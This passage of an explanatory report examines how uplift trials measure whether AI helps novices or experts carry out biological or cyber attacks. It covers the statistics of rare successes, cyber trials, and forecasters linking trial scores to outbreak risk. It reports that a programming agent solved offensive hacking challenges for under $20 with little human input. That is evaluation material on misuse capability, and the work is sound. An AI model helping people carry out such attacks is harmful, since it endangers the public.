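A null result on one route is still some evidence about similar routes. In the account METR published, Righetti considers the laboratory trial informative about many threats because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. That is reasonable for routes that depend on the same skills, but less convincing for a route that avoids the step at which most participants failed.

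### When one success is enough

Employers who want to know whether AI makes their staff more productive can use an average. Someone worried about a catastrophe wants to know the chance that anybody succeeds. If *N* people each make one independent attempt with a chance *p* of success,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 100 attempts, raising *p* from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the chance of at least one success from 9.5% to 18.1%. No affordable trial could detect the average gain of a tenth of a percentage point, because 80% power would require about 23,500 people per group. With 75 people per group, as in the laboratory trial, there is an 80% chance that nobody in either group would succeed.

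Average marks can be even more misleading. Suppose a plan needs 80 points out of 100 to work. Without AI, people average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. With AI, some people do much better and others follow bad advice, so the average falls to 48 and the standard deviation rises to 15. If the marks follow a bell curve, the share of people above 80 rises from about 0.13% to 1.6%. Among 100 people, the chance that at least one has a workable plan rises from 13% to 81%, even though the average uplift is negative.

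The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans using either Beam, a new model from the company Reflection, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, though it cited the small sample and one significant outlier as limitations. An outlier can distort the average in a small study, but if that person did unusually well, the most useful thing to find out would be how they did it and whether other people could do the same.

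The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If everyone relies on the same wrong answer from the same model, they all fail together, and 100 attempts are not much more likely to produce a success than one. If attackers learn from each other's failures, the risk could be higher than the formula gives. The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. Doubling the attempts from 100 to 200 while *p* stays at 0.1% also gives an 18.1% chance of at least one success. AI could increase the number of attempts by persuading people that a project is feasible, and a trial that assigns everyone to make an attempt can't measure that effect.

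Researchers can partly solve the problem of rare success by measuring individual steps. If a project has four steps and AI raises the success rate at each from 20% to 24%, the chance of completing all four doubles, from 0.16% to 0.33%. Detecting a 4-point gain at each step takes far fewer people than detecting the change in the final outcome. But multiplying the success rates assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, which was not true in the laboratory trial.

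### Novices or experts?

The choice of stand-ins also depends on which attackers are the greater concern. Many safety policies refer to novices, and the largest biology trials have recruited them. Some biosecurity researchers think this focus on novices is a mistake and that help to experts matters more.

The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million attempted an attack, a country of 100 million people, 100,000 of them experts in the relevant science, would have about 100 novice attackers and 0.1 expert attackers. If AI raised each novice attacker's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, it would add 0.01 expected successes. To add as many among experts, it would have to raise their chance by 10 percentage points, a thousand times as much. Experts also need less help, since they can already do much of the work.

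One reason to study experts instead is that novices may gain nothing from a model. When a project has many difficult steps, a novice who gets help with three of them still fails if a fourth remains impossible. An expert may be stuck on only one step, and is better able to ask precise questions and reject wrong answers. Experts could also do more damage if they succeed. The assumption that they are no more likely to attack than anyone else is also doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

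The argument about timing is the most relevant to evaluation. If experts can use a new ability before novices can, a trial with experts gives an earlier warning. If a developer waits for novices to succeed, experts may already have had dangerous help for years.

Biology trials don't settle the dispute. OpenAI's study compared experts with students, but neither group's gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview with biologists included no novices. Both studies tested written work. Righetti says trials with expert teams would be harder to run than the one with novices, because such teams are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer supervision.

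People with some training may be a better choice than novices or experts. They are more numerous than experts, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that they may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Gupta and colleagues recruited roughly this group in three of their four fields, requiring at least one relevant university-level course but excluding anyone with a degree in the subject.

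### What happened in cybersecurity

Aguirre and colleagues included both novices and more technical people in their trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three sequences of hacking exercises on deliberately vulnerable systems. Half could use AI models as chatbots.

On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. If each of the four groups (novice or technical, with or without AI) had about 40 people, chance could easily produce a 13-point difference between the novice and technical uplifts. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences,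 with or without AI. Refusals also hindered half of the participants with AI.

A contest run by the company Hack The Box had a similar result. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of 958 human teams overall, but only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best human team solved 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box reported that elite teams with AI worked three to four times as fast, so AI may improve experts' speed more than their success rate.

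Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Ratios also have a lower maximum when the human teams solve more of the challenges, which may explain part of the narrowing.

Soon after the RAND trial, AI agents made its results a much weaker guide to what novices could do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking into their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

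This weakens the argument that experts always provide the earlier warning, although it was not a human uplift study, since no novices took part, and the challenges had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The technical participants had also failed at the harder challenges with chatbots, so testing them instead of novices would have given little warning of what happened a few months later. When an agent does the whole job, novices and experts can gain an ability at almost the same time. The technical participants were not elite hackers, though, and an elite group might have shown signs of the ability earlier. In laboratory biology, where someone still has to do the physical work, experts are more likely to benefit first.

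### From a score to a risk

A trial measures success at a task, whoever takes part, but a government ultimately wants to know how likely a disaster is. Parry and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked people to estimate how the two are related. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, they asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

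| | Internet only | With AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 people, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The virologists were the least accurate on how many novices would succeed, perhaps because the tasks seem easy to people who do them every day. But their medians imply the smallest ratio, so they were more accurate than the superforecasters on the relative effect of AI. With such small groups, none of the differences in forecasts was statistically significant at the 5% level.

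Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

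The forecasters then imagined that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeding. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. For a success rate of 50%, their median estimate was 1.3%. On these figures, each extra 10 percentage points of success adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk. Extrapolating to zero success gives a risk of about 0.2%, two thirds of the original 0.3%.

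That pattern makes sense because laboratory accidents and attacks by experts would remain possible even if no novice could do the work. A novice who succeeded in the laboratory would also still face everything the trial left out. The forecasters accordingly thought the trial's score was more closely linked to novices' ability to complete a full laboratory project than to an outbreak.

These numbers are the beliefs of informed people, and it will be hard to tell from events who is right. A year without an outbreak has a probability of 99.7% if the risk is 0.3% and 99.3% if it is 0.7%, so 2028 will probably pass without an outbreak, which would be very little evidence for either figure over the other. The forecasts of outbreak risk moved closer together in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so the closer forecasts may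 not be more accurate.

The 15 people who predicted the trial's results most accurately still disagreed about the risk. The middle half of their initial estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference.
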